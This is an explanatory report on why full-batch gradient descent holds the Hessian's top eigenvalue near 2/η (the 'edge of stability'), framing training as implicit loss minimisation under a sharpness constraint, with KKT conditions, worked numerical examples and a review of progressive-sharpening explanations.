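# Gradient descent as implicit constrained optimisation: minimising loss under a sharpness ceiling set by the learning rate

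## What is sharpness, and why does the learning rate set a ceiling on it?

Gradient descent is the basic method for training a neural network. It starts from some initial weights, computes the direction in which the training error falls fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats. The length of each step depends on the learning rate, η, which the user picks in advance. Training is slow if η is small and diverges if η is too large. Experiments since about 2020 indicate that η also limits how strongly curved a region of the error surface training can occupy for long, and that this limit is 2/η. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) made the claim precise by proposing that gradient descent behaves as if it minimised the error subject to the constraint that the largest curvature is at most 2/η.

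### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, which we can collect in a vector w. The loss L(w) is a number that measures how badly the network with weights w does on the training examples. One common choice is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Another is the cross-entropy, which is large when a classifier gives the right class a low probability. Training searches for a w with a small loss.

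The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of first derivatives of L, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent goes the other way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here t counts the steps. In the full-batch version, every step uses the gradient over all the training examples. Practitioners nearly always use a small random batch instead, because each step then takes less computation. The full-batch version is the natural place to start because it has no randomness, and everything below is about it unless otherwise stated.

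The first derivatives of the loss give its slope, and the second derivatives give its curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. A function of d weights has a second derivative for every pair of weights, and the Hessian H(w) is the d × d matrix of these derivatives. It has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions v that the matrix only scales, so that Hv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along v. In a long narrow valley, the eigenvalue is large for the direction across the valley and small for the direction along the floor. Where the surface bends downwards, as it does across a ridge, the eigenvalue is negative.

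The sharpness S(w) is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at w, and u is the corresponding eigenvector. The literature also uses "sharpness" for other quantities, often ones thought to be linked to how well a network does on new data. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use it only for the largest eigenvalue and explicitly make no claim of such a link. This report uses the word the same way.

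The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so researchers don't compute it in full. They estimate its top eigenvalue with iterative methods that only require repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. This still takes a lot of computation, and *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that most existing studies use networks of around 10 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

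### Where the number 2/η comes from

Take a single weight x and the loss L(x) = ½Sx². Its slope at x is Sx, its curvature is S everywhere, and its minimum is at zero. One step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηS x(t) = (1 − ηS) x(t)

Every step therefore multiplies x by the same number, 1 − ηS. If ηS is between 0 and 1, x approaches zero from one side. If ηS is exactly 1, x reaches zero in a single step. Between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative but smaller than one in size, so x crosses the minimum at every step and lands closer each time. At ηS = 2, x alternates between two opposite points forever. If ηS is above 2, which means S is above 2/η, x lands further from the minimum at every step.

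With η = 0.1 the ceiling is 20. Starting from x = 1, three steps on either side of it look like this:

| Step | x, for S = 19 | Loss, for S = 19 | x, for S = 21 | Loss, for S = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.50 | 1 | 10.50 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 7.70 | −1.1 | 12.71 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 6.23 | 1.21 | 15.37 |
| 3 | −0.729 | 5.05 | −1.331 | 18.60 |

The two curvatures differ by about 10%, but after fifty steps the size of x is about 0.005 for S = 19 and about 117 for S = 21.

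With several weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Each step multiplies the weights' displacement from the minimum along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, and gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89. The weights still approach the minimum along the shallow direction, slightly faster than before, but they move further from it with each step along the steep one, so the run diverges. One eigenvalue above the ceiling is enough to cause this, so the ceiling applies to the largest eigenvalue.

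The ceiling 2/η applies only to positive curvature. For a negative eigenvalue λ, the multiplier is 1 + η|λ|, which exceeds one for every positive learning rate, so a smaller η slows the escape but doesn't prevent it. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found persistent negative curvature in every language-model training run it examined, yet the real training remained stable.

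Near any given w, a neural network's loss can be approximated by the quadratic with the same value, gradient and Hessian at that point (its second-order Taylor approximation). Wherever S(w) is above 2/η, gradient descent on this quadratic would oscillate along u with growing amplitude. The stable region is the set of weights where S(w) is at most 2/η. Halving the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 100 to 200, so the stable region then includes weights with up to twice the sharpness.

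### The descent lemma

Optimisation theory arrives at the same number by a route that does not need the loss to be quadratic. Suppose that the sharpness is at most some number ℓ at every w. Then the loss cannot curve upwards faster than a parabola of curvature ℓ, and for any step d

L(w + d) ≤ L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + ½ℓ‖d‖²

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. This inequality is what the field calls smoothness; for a loss with continuous second derivatives, as Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, notes, it is equivalent to the upper bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues. Now let d be the gradient descent step, −η∇L(w). The middle term becomes −η‖∇L(w)‖² and the last one ½ℓη²‖∇L(w)‖². Together they give the descent lemma, here in the form in which Damian and colleagues state it:

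L(w(t+1)) ≤ L(w(t)) − ½η(2 − ηℓ) ‖∇L(w(t))‖²

The factor ½η(2 − ηℓ) is positive exactly when η is below 2/ℓ. Every step then lowers the loss, unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/ℓ, which gives a popular rule of thumb for choosing the learning rate.

For the quadratic ½Sx², the lemma holds with equality, so it gives the exact change in loss. When S = 21 and η = 0.1, the factor is −0.005, and the squared gradient at x = 1 is 441. The loss therefore rises by 0.005 × 441 = 2.205, from 10.5 to about 12.71, as in the table.

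Summing the lemma over many steps shows that the gradients must eventually become small. If they stayed large, the loss would have to drop by a fixed amount again and again, and *Mathematics of Data Science (2026)* points out that this is impossible for a function with a lower bound. Chewi's version gives a rate, showing that for η at most 1/ℓ, the smallest gradient among the first N steps has length at most √(2(L(w(0)) − L*)/(Nη)), where L* is the lowest value of the loss. Gradient descent therefore reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, though the loss there may still be high.

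This argument requires the sharpness to stay below 2/η. The lemma assumes this everywhere, but the proofs need it only near the path that training takes. Without this condition, we cannot conclude from the lemma whether the next step will raise or lower the loss. By 2024, direct measurements had shown that the sharpness does not stay below 2/η throughout training. It had been natural to infer that it did, since gradient descent evidently does train neural networks. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the picture that traditional analyses suggest.

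### What full-batch training does

The measurements come from the 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues, which started this line of research. Their running example is a small fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units each. They trained it on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

They first used a learning rate of 2/600, low enough that the sharpness never reached its ceiling of 600. With mean squared error as the loss, the sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose for the rest of training, until the network classified 99% of its training images correctly. They called this tendency progressive sharpening, and its causes are still only partly understood.

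Next they trained the same network at η = 0.01, where the ceiling is 200. When the sharpness reached 200, they paused the run, recorded the top eigenvector, and then tracked the weights' position along it. As the quadratic calculation predicts, the weights swung back and forth with growing amplitude. For about 200 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling, but around step 215 it spiked.

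On a true quadratic, the run would have diverged from that point. In the actual network, the loss came back down and kept falling over the next several hundred steps, with many brief rises. The sharpness settled at 200 or just above, because the oscillations themselves kept it from rising further. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

When training was repeated at different learning rates η, the sharpness in each run levelled off just above that run's 2/η, by a minuscule amount with mean squared error and by a small but visible margin with cross-entropy. The loss fell at every step until the sharpness crossed 2/η, and unevenly after that. In this example, all the runs also followed the same path at first. When the sharpness is plotted against the number of steps multiplied by η, the curves coincide until each reaches its own ceiling. The shared path is that of gradient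 flow, the continuous path that gradient descent would trace with infinitely small steps. Many of the other networks behaved the same way, though not all.

The quadratic approximation of the loss correctly predicts where the sharpness ceiling is, but not what happens after training crosses it. Cohen and colleagues showed this by switching from the real loss to its quadratic approximation at the current weights, at six points during a run with η = 2/200, and continuing gradient descent on the approximation. At steps 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, before the sharpness had reached the ceiling, the two losses nearly overlapped. At steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000, the loss on the approximation quickly exploded while the real loss kept improving.

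The case for calling this typical is that the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near it in every family of networks tested. The experiments on the 5,000 images used eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with several activation functions, each trained with both losses. Further experiments used convolutional networks with batch normalisation (a widely used rescaling of a network's internal signals), a Transformer for language modelling on the WikiText-2 corpus, a small network fitted to polynomials, and a 20-layer network with no activation functions. Those on the full CIFAR-10 training set used three standard image classifiers, two VGG networks and a ResNet.

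Under gradient flow, the sharpness of one of the paper's VGG networks rose from 6.4 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay in the stable region throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the ceiling is only 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps. Resetting the learning rate at every step to 1/S(w), the value the descent lemma recommends, didn't help the small tanh network, which trained more slowly than with a learning rate fixed at one over its initial sharpness.

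There are exceptions, most of which are listed in the original paper. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness often falls near the end of training, once the network classifies almost everything correctly. In shallow or very wide networks, or on easy tasks, the sharpness may rise too little to reach the ceiling at ordinary learning rates. In networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero, the plateau sometimes begins slightly below 2/η. With batch normalisation and very small learning rates, the sharpness measured at each step's weights sometimes stayed below the ceiling, and the expected plateau appeared only at points between the weights of successive steps.

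A more serious limitation is that these networks are small by the standards of 2026, and nobody trains large ones with full-batch gradient descent. The most direct evidence on large models so far comes from Cai and colleagues, who had to generalise the definition to cover random batches and a different optimiser. They found that the edge of stability was common but not universal in language models of up to 787 million parameters.

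Earlier papers contained parts of this finding. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) reported that gradient descent at η = 0.1 ended at solutions with an average sharpness of 19.6 and 19.8 on two image datasets, against a theoretical maximum of 20. *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues, 2020) assumed in a simplified model that sharpness grows until training becomes unstable and then shrinks. For full batches this amounts to the edge of stability, but the paper's experiments used only random batches.

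### Cutting the learning rate in mid-training

A plateau at 2/η has more than one possible explanation. The sharpness may have stopped growing because the learning rate earlier steered the weights into a region where the curvature happens to level off. Or whatever drives the sharpness up may still be at work, but something that depends on η holds it back. Changing η in the middle of a run should have different effects under the two explanations.

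Cohen and colleagues made that change after training the small tanh network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, with the sharpness hovering around 200. At step 6,000 they cut the learning rate to 2/300, which raised the ceiling from 200 to 300 without changing the weights, the data or the loss. If the sharpness had levelled off for a reason unrelated to the learning rate, it should have stayed near 200. Instead, it began to rise at once and stopped only when it reached the new ceiling of 300.

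They repeated the experiment with the fully connected tanh network and a convolutional ReLU network, using both losses and several starting learning rates. They chose by hand when to cut the learning rate, but say they did not select favourable cases. Each time, the sharpness started rising again as soon as the learning rate dropped, and kept rising until it reached the new 2/η or training ended.

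This is how a constrained optimiser behaves when it minimises one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Somebody walking downhill in a fenced field may reach the fence and then continue down along it. At the fence the constraint is "active", meaning that it stops the walker from going further in that direction. To test whether a constraint is active, one can loosen it slightly and see whether the solution moves. Cutting the learning rate raises the limit on the sharpness, and the sharpness rises. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the learning rate "imposes an implicit 2/η constraint on the sharpness", and that this constraint is active at the edge of stability.

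Wu and colleagues had in effect tried the opposite in 2018. They took a solution with a sharpness of 19.7, which gradient descent had found at η = 0.1, and restarted gradient descent from it at η = 0.3 and η = 0.5, where the ceilings are about 6.7 and 4. Gradient descent left the solution, as they had predicted from their stability analysis.

The experiment nonetheless supports much less than the full comparison with constrained optimisation. The sharpness rises when its ceiling rises, which shows that training keeps pushing the sharpness up against a limit that moves with η. This does not show that the weights follow the path a constrained optimiser would take, since many different paths keep the sharpness at 200 while the loss falls. Cohen and colleagues introduced the comparison with the word "intuitively", did not write down a constrained problem, and listed how gradient descent avoids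 diverging among their open questions.

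## What is the constrained problem, and what would it mean to solve it?

Damian and colleagues turned the comparison that the 2021 experiments had suggested into an explicit problem:

minimise L(w) subject to S(w) ≤ 2/η

The weights that satisfy the inequality make up the feasible set, which here is the stable region. The learning rate enters the problem only through the ceiling. Gradient descent never computes S(w), so if it solves this problem, it does so as a side effect of taking steps of finite length.

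### Conditions for a solution

The constraint is inactive at a feasible point w if S(w) < 2/η and active if S(w) = 2/η. Where it is inactive, small moves in every direction stay feasible, so w can be a local minimum only if the gradient of the loss is zero there, as in the unconstrained problem.

Where the constraint is active, the weights cannot move in directions that raise the sharpness. Let ∇S(w) be the gradient of the sharpness, the direction in weight space in which the sharpness rises fastest. To first order, a small move d keeps the sharpness at or below the ceiling if ∇S·d ≤ 0, and it lowers the loss if ∇L·d < 0. At a local minimum of the constrained problem, no move can do both. So −∇L must point along ∇S, because moving along any component perpendicular to ∇S would lower the loss without changing the sharpness. This means −∇L = μ∇S for some μ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier.

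The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions cover both cases at once:

- ∇L(w) + μ∇S(w) = 0
- S(w) ≤ 2/η
- μ ≥ 0
- μ(2/η − S(w)) = 0

The last line means that μ can be positive only where the sharpness has reached the ceiling. A KKT point is a w for which some μ satisfies all four lines. Every constrained local minimum is a KKT point if S is differentiable there and, when the constraint is active, ∇S is nonzero. But a KKT point need not be a constrained local minimum, just as a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum in ordinary calculus.

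The multiplier μ measures how strongly the sharpness ceiling constrains the loss. If the ceiling rises by a small amount, the loss at the constrained minimum falls by about μ times that amount.

### A worked example

Take two weights, x and y, and the loss

L(x, y) = ½(20 + y)x² − 0.5y + 0.25y²

This is a valley with its floor along x = 0. The curvature across the valley is 20 + y, so the walls steepen as y grows. On the floor the loss is −0.5y + 0.25y², which falls as y increases to 1. Moving downhill along the floor toward y = 1 from below therefore increases the sharpness.

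The gradient is ((20 + y)x, ½x² − 0.5 + 0.5y), and the Hessian has 20 + y and 0.5 on its diagonal and x off the diagonal. Without a constraint, the minimum is at (0, 1), where the loss is −0.25 and the sharpness is 21. With η = 0.1 the ceiling is 20, so this minimum is infeasible.

The feasible set, S ≤ 20, is where the matrix 20I − H has no negative eigenvalue (I is the identity matrix). This matrix has diagonal entries −y and 19.5 and off-diagonal entries −x, so its determinant is −19.5y − x². Because 19.5 is positive, the eigenvalue condition holds exactly when the determinant is at least zero, which means y ≤ −x²/19.5. The feasible set is therefore everything on or below a shallow parabola that opens downward from the origin.

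At the origin, the sharpness is exactly 20, the loss gradient is (0, −0.5), and the sharpness gradient is (0, 1). The first KKT condition becomes −0.5 + μ = 0, so μ = 0.5, and the other three conditions also hold. The origin is also a local minimum of the constrained problem. At every other feasible point with y above −20, the terms ½(20 + y)x² and −0.5y + 0.25y² are nonnegative and at least one is positive, so the loss is higher than its value of 0 at the origin.

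Smaller learning rates raise the ceiling and move the solution along the valley floor:

| η | Ceiling | Constrained minimum | Loss there | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.0976 | 20.5 | (0, 0.5) | −0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 0.0952 | 21 | (0, 1) | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 22.2 | (0, 1) | −0.25 | 0 |

Once the ceiling reaches 21, the constraint stops affecting the answer.

The same loss shows why "local" matters. The constrained problem has no global solution, because far below y = −20 the valley turns into a ridge and the loss falls without limit inside the stable region. At (√21, −20), where the sharpness is only about 4.8, the gradient is zero and the KKT conditions hold with μ = 0, but the point is a saddle, not a local minimum.

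### What makes the general problem hard

The stable region in the example is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It is convex because the loss has no terms above third order. The Hessian of such a loss changes linearly with the weights, so its largest eigenvalue is a convex function of them. The Hessian of a neural network's loss does not generally change linearly, so the network's stable region need not be convex.

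The constrained problem can have more than one local minimum, even with a single weight. Suppose the loss has curvature 30 around its minimum and 10 further out on both sides, with a smooth change in between. Under a sharpness ceiling of 20, the feasible set has two separate pieces, one on each side of the minimum. The inner edge of each piece is a constrained local minimum, and the two edges can have different losses. A method that starts in the left piece and never leaves the feasible set will end at that piece's inner edge, even if the loss is lower at the other one. The nearest feasible point may also not be unique, since some point between the pieces is equally far from both.

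Another difficulty is that the sharpness S is the largest of several eigenvalues, so it is not smooth everywhere. If the top two eigenvalues are 20 + a and 20 + b, then S = 20 + max(a, b), and its graph has a crease where a = b. On the crease there is no single ∇S to put into the KKT conditions. Damian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the second eigenvalue stays below c/η for some c < 2, and they stopped their experiments when it reached 1.9/η. Cohen and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on central flows, report that it is more common for several eigenvalues to be at the ceiling. They replace the inequality on S with the equivalent requirement that the matrix (2/η)I − H(w) have no negative eigenvalue. This matrix varies smoothly with w, but the multiplier then has to be a matrix too.

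### The constrained path

A solution is a point, whereas training is a trajectory, so the comparison also needs a rule for moving through the stable region. Projected gradient descent alternates an ordinary step with a correction:

w(t+1) = proj( w(t) − η∇L(w(t)) )

Here proj(w) is the feasible point nearest to w. If the ordinary step lands inside the feasible set, the correction does nothing.

In the example, a path starting at (0, −1), where the sharpness is 19, follows the ordinary step y → 0.95y + 0.05 along the floor. After 13 steps y is about −0.027, and the fourteenth would take it to 0.025, just over the ceiling. The projection returns it to 0. After that, each ordinary step moves y to 0.05 and each projection returns it to 0, so the path stays at the constrained minimum. Ordinary gradient descent has no projection step, so something else would have to hold it there.

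Projected gradient flow is the continuous version. It uses the tangent cone of the stable region, the set of directions in which one can move from w while remaining feasible to first order. In the interior this is every direction. With one eigenvalue at the ceiling it is a half-space, the set of all v with ∇S·v ≤ 0. The flow moves along whichever direction in the cone is closest to the negative gradient:

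dw/dt = η proj_T(−∇L(w))

with T for the tangent cone at w. When one eigenvalue is at the ceiling, there are two possibilities. If −∇L already lies in the half-space, the projection changes nothing and the path follows gradient flow away from the boundary. If −∇L points out of the stable region, the projection removes its component along ∇S and the path slides along the boundary at constant sharpness. One formula covers both:

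dw/dt = −η(∇L + μ∇S), where μ = max(0, −∇L·∇S / ‖∇S‖²)

So the multiplier is defined everywhere on the boundary, as the coefficient on ∇S that cancels the outward push. At the origin in the example, the multiplier is again 0.5 and the velocity is zero.

A path can slide for a long time before it stops, or never stop. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) uses a loss with a two-dimensional valley floor, whose sharpness at position (p, q) is 3 plus the distance from the centre. With η = 0.3 the ceiling is about 6.67, so the stable part of the floor is a disc of radius 3.67. The floor slopes gently down towards larger p. Projected gradient flow on this floor goes straight to the rim, then follows it to the point with the largest p. There the slope is perpendicular to the rim, and the KKT conditions hold. Damian and colleagues use a toy loss similar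 to the worked example, but with a third weight, z, and the loss keeps falling as z grows. On that loss the constrained path stays at x = y = 0 while z increases by η at every step forever.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along projected gradient flow. It falls at the rate η‖proj_T(−∇L)‖², which is zero only where the projected gradient is zero, and under the differentiability assumptions above, these points are the KKT points. The loss falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same weights, because projecting the negative gradient onto the cone cannot lengthen it.

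### Two definitions of the stable set

The set onto which Damian and colleagues project is smaller than the stable region. Their set, which they write as M, contains the weights that satisfy two conditions:

S(w) ≤ 2/η and ∇L(w)·u(w) = 0

The second condition requires the loss to have no slope along the top eigenvector u. Near the origin of the worked example, the stable region is the whole area under the parabola, while M is only the valley floor, the half-line x = 0, y ≤ 0.

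The condition exists because, at a sharpness of exactly 2/η, a reference path that started on the valley wall would bounce from side to side indefinitely. Restricting the path to the floor removes the bounce from the reference and leaves the theory to explain it. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), a minibatch analysis, still defines its reference path by projection onto M.

Damian and colleagues say in a footnote that the condition does not affect the stationary points of their projected descent. This is true in the worked example, where ∇S and u are perpendicular at the origin, but it need not hold for the plain problem. A KKT point of that problem satisfies ∇L·u = −μ∇S·u, so when μ is positive, the point lies in M only if the sharpness does not change, to first order, along u.

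The condition also rules out some very simple networks. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues, 2023) studies scalar linear networks, which multiply D weights together and compare the product π with a target of 1. The loss is ½(π − 1)². It depends on the weights only through π, so its gradient is always parallel to the gradient of π. Close to a minimum, the top eigenvector u is parallel to it too. The slope along u is therefore nonzero wherever the loss is small but not zero, so M contains none of the points that training would have to pass through on its way to zero loss.

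For these networks, M splits into two disconnected parts. One part is the set of stable minima, where the loss is zero. For depth 3, Kreisler and colleagues found numerically that the other part lies where the two smallest weights are equal and π is ½, so the loss there is exactly 0.125. The top two eigenvalues are also equal there, so u is not unique. No smooth path within M connects the two parts, and Kreisler and colleagues conclude that the theory of Damian and colleagues cannot explain the edge of stability in scalar networks, even though these networks exhibit it.

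Cohen and colleagues define the stable region by S(w) ≤ 2/η alone and cite this case as a reason. Their path can cross the valley walls. They also don't need the extra condition to suppress the bounce, because their path is a continuous flow, which does not overshoot.

### What "solving" the problem could mean

The statement that gradient descent solves the constrained problem can stand for any of three claims:

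- **Bounded sharpness:** the sharpness stays near or below 2/η.
- **Tracking:** the weights stay close to the constrained path.
- **Arrival:** training ends at a constrained minimum.

The 2021 measurements support bounded sharpness but not tracking. Projected gradient flow changes the negative gradient by the smallest Euclidean distance of any flow that holds the sharpness at 2/η. Cohen and colleagues point out in the central-flows paper that there was no prior reason to expect gradient descent to follow this flow rather than another, and the corresponding flows for the adaptive optimisers in the same paper do not minimise that distance.

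Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent tracks the constrained path under assumptions that include a single eigenvalue at the ceiling and a loss gradient that keeps pushing the sharpness up along that path. The proof covers only on the order of 1/ε steps, where ε = η√α and α = −∇L·∇S measures the upward push. The theorem also predicts the sharpness during these steps, so bounded sharpness follows from it.

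The two later derivations assume the ceiling as a premise. Cohen and colleagues start from the experimental finding that eigenvalues stop rising at 2/η, and work out which averaged path is consistent with it. They call the derivation informal, and their evidence that this path tracks gradient descent comes from numerical comparisons with real networks. Berthier studies a loss g + εh, in which g forms a steep valley and εh is a weak slope along its floor. As ε shrinks to zero, gradient descent follows the gradient flow of h confined to the part of the floor with sharpness at most 2/η. The calculation is formal, without a proof of convergence, and it assumes that the limiting path exists and respects the ceiling. Berthier does not know how to derive the ceiling by this method, and notes that one can build artificial losses that violate it. The ceiling also fails in the worked example if x starts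 at exactly zero, because gradient descent then has no displacement across the valley to amplify into oscillations, and it passes the ceiling on its way to (0, 1).

Some models track training without imposing a sharpness ceiling. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) uses a pair of differential equations to model the midpoint of two successive iterates and the spread between them, and the threshold 2/η emerges from these equations. The midpoint can settle at a critical point of the loss where the sharpness is above 2/η, while the oscillation around it continues. This point violates the sharpness constraint, so two models can both track training closely without both implying that it ends at a constrained minimum. A later paper, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026), recovers the constrained flow by averaging the rod model over a longer timescale.

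The literature makes stronger claims about reaching a solution than its proofs support. Damian and colleagues write in their introduction that gradient descent "implicitly solves" the constrained problem, and an appendix describes this as their primary result. But in their section on future work, they say that their local theorem is not enough to prove convergence to a stationary point, and they list convergence to KKT points as an open question. Cohen and colleagues claim only tracking. Even perfect tracking would not guarantee reaching a solution, because the constrained path may stop at a saddle or move along the boundary forever.

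For small models, there are proofs that gradient descent arrives at a solution of the constrained problem. Kreisler and colleagues consider the sharpness of the point that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. If a scalar network's weights lie in a suitable set, this sharpness is 5% below the ceiling, and the loss is at most 0.00005, then gradient descent converges to zero loss at a sharpness no more than 10% below the ceiling. The end point solves the constrained problem exactly, because a squared error cannot be negative. Every other stable point with zero loss also solves it, with μ = 0. When a network can fit its training data perfectly, we therefore learn little from arrival about which solution training finds, and tracking is the more informative claim.

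Gradient descent can also fail to converge to any minimum. In *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025) analyse gradient descent started close enough to the solutions of a class of least-squares problems that includes scalar networks. They prove that it converges to a global minimum as long as the flattest one has sharpness at most 2/η. At slightly larger learning rates, no global minimum is feasible, and gradient descent ends up alternating between two points, one on each side of the flattest minimum.

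## Why does training run up against the ceiling?

The constraint S(w) ≤ 2/η affects training only if the sharpness reaches that value, so the constrained account needs something that drives the sharpness up. Damian and colleagues assume that something does, and Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, describe the causes as still poorly understood.

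### The progressive sharpening coefficient

Along gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L, the chain rule gives the rate at which the sharpness changes:

dS/dt = ∇S·dw/dt = −∇L·∇S = α

The number α is the progressive sharpening coefficient. Wherever the sharpness S is differentiable, gradient flow raises it exactly when α is positive, and one step of gradient descent changes it by ηα to first order. If α is positive at the ceiling, it is also the numerator of the multiplier μ.

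On the valley floor in the worked example above, α = 0.5(1 − y), which is positive until the unconstrained minimum at y = 1. The valley narrows downhill only because the formula for the loss makes it narrow. Nobody designs a neural network's loss to do this, and saying that α is positive only restates the observation that the sharpness rises. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* links the sign of α to feature learning, the change in a network's internal representations during training, but this link does not explain why learning should make the loss more curved.

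### Larger weights, more sensitive outputs

Most explanations start from a decomposition of the Hessian. Let f_i be the network's output on example i, y_i the right answer, and J the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the weights. For the mean squared error,

H = (2/n) JᵀJ + (2/n) Σ (f_i − y_i) ∇²f_i

The first term, the Gauss–Newton term, is large when small changes in the weights change the outputs a lot. The second term shrinks as the errors shrink. In classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton term also contains the second derivative of the cross-entropy. Cohen and colleagues found that the top eigenvalue of this term closely approximates the sharpness in their classifiers, so the sharpness rises largely because the outputs become more sensitive to the weights.

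The smallest example is the scalar network of depth two, with output f = ab and loss ½(ab − 1)². Its Gauss–Newton term has the single nonzero eigenvalue a² + b², and under gradient flow

d(a² + b²)/dt = −4(f − 1)f

The right side is positive while f is between 0 and 1. To raise the output, training has to enlarge the weights, and a larger a makes the output more sensitive to b. When training starts at a = b = 0.1, the eigenvalue grows from 0.02 to 2. The full sharpness first falls from 0.99 to 0.5, because the second term of the Hessian dominates early on, and then rises to 2. If training starts at a = b = 2, the output is too large, so the weights shrink and the sharpness falls from 11 to 2. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) finds the same dependence on the starting point in an exactly solvable model, where small initial weights lead to sharpening and large ones to flattening.

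In *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, Li, Wang and Li (2022) apply a similar idea to deeper networks. They write the output as Aᵀh(x), where A holds the weights of the last layer and h(x) is everything before it. The derivative of the output with respect to any earlier weight contains A as a factor, so a longer A should mean a higher sharpness. In a two-layer linear network, a five-layer tanh network and a ResNet-18, the length of A and the sharpness did move in the same direction at most steps. Gradient flow changes this length according to

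d‖A‖²/dt = −(4/n) Σ (f_i − y_i) f_i

which has the same form as the equation for the two-weight network. If the outputs start at zero and approach the labels without overshooting, the sum is negative and A grows.

Li and colleagues prove part of this for wide two-layer linear networks. Their theorem requires that the largest eigenvalue of the data matrix XᵀX be at least twice the second, and that the labels have a substantial component along each eigenvector of XᵀX. The sharpness, which they define through JJᵀ, then rises at every step until either the loss is small or the top eigenvalue of a slightly corrected version of JJᵀ passes 1/η, which is half the ceiling. The theorem does not cover the rest of the climb. For other networks, the link between A and the sharpness has been observed but not proved, and it weakens over longer periods. In the ResNet-18, A kept growing while the sharpness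 hovered around 2/η, and Li and colleagues accept that other layers must matter too.

Sharpening does not require layers at all. Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022), in *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability*, study models whose outputs are quadratic functions of the weights. With one output, whose error is z, and loss ½z², gradient flow gives

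d‖J‖²/dt = −2z Σ ω_i J_i²

where the ω_i are the eigenvalues of the output's second-derivative matrix and the J_i are the components of its gradient along the eigenvectors. When the output is linear in the weights, every ω_i is zero and the curvature never changes. The two-weight network is the case with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

For a model with many outputs and random coefficients, the top eigenvalue of JJᵀ provably has an expected rate of change of zero at the start of training, but a positive expected second derivative, proportional to the variance of the initial errors. On average, curvature therefore rises slowly at first and then speeds up, and it rises faster when the initial errors are larger. For a model with two weights and eigenvalues 1 and −ε, gradient descent from suitable starting points provably ends with a curvature at 2/η or below it by a margin of order ε.

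Their results on a real network were less encouraging. They replaced a small fully connected network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with its quadratic expansion at initialisation. The expansion tracked the top eigenvalue for a while but missed the period of sharpening. Sharpening can therefore occur in a model as simple as a quadratic one, but in this network it depended on terms that the initial expansion leaves out.

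### How the data affect sharpening

Cohen and colleagues trained networks with gradient flow to avoid instability, and found that the sharpness rose further with more training examples. It also rose further as they increased the depth from one to four hidden layers.

Yoo and colleagues explain the effect of the data in a linear network with one neuron per layer. Let σ_i be the singular values of the matrix of N training inputs, in decreasing order, and d_i the component of the labels along the corresponding left singular vector. They define the difficulty of the dataset as

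Q = Σ d_i²/σ_i²

This is the squared length of the shortest linear predictor that fits the data exactly. It is large when the labels depend on directions in which the inputs vary little, because the predictor then needs large coefficients. For two layers of equal weight norm, they prove that the sharpness at a solution with zero loss satisfies

(1/N)(σ₁²√Q + d₁²/√Q) ≤ S ≤ (1/N)(σ₁²√Q + Σd_i²/√Q)

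With a single example, x = 1 and y = 1, both bounds equal 2, the value the two-weight network reached above. In two-class subsets of CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, Q grew with the number of examples, which fits the larger rise in sharpness with more examples. Yoo and colleagues report that Q also predicts how much sharpness rises in larger, nonlinear fully connected networks.

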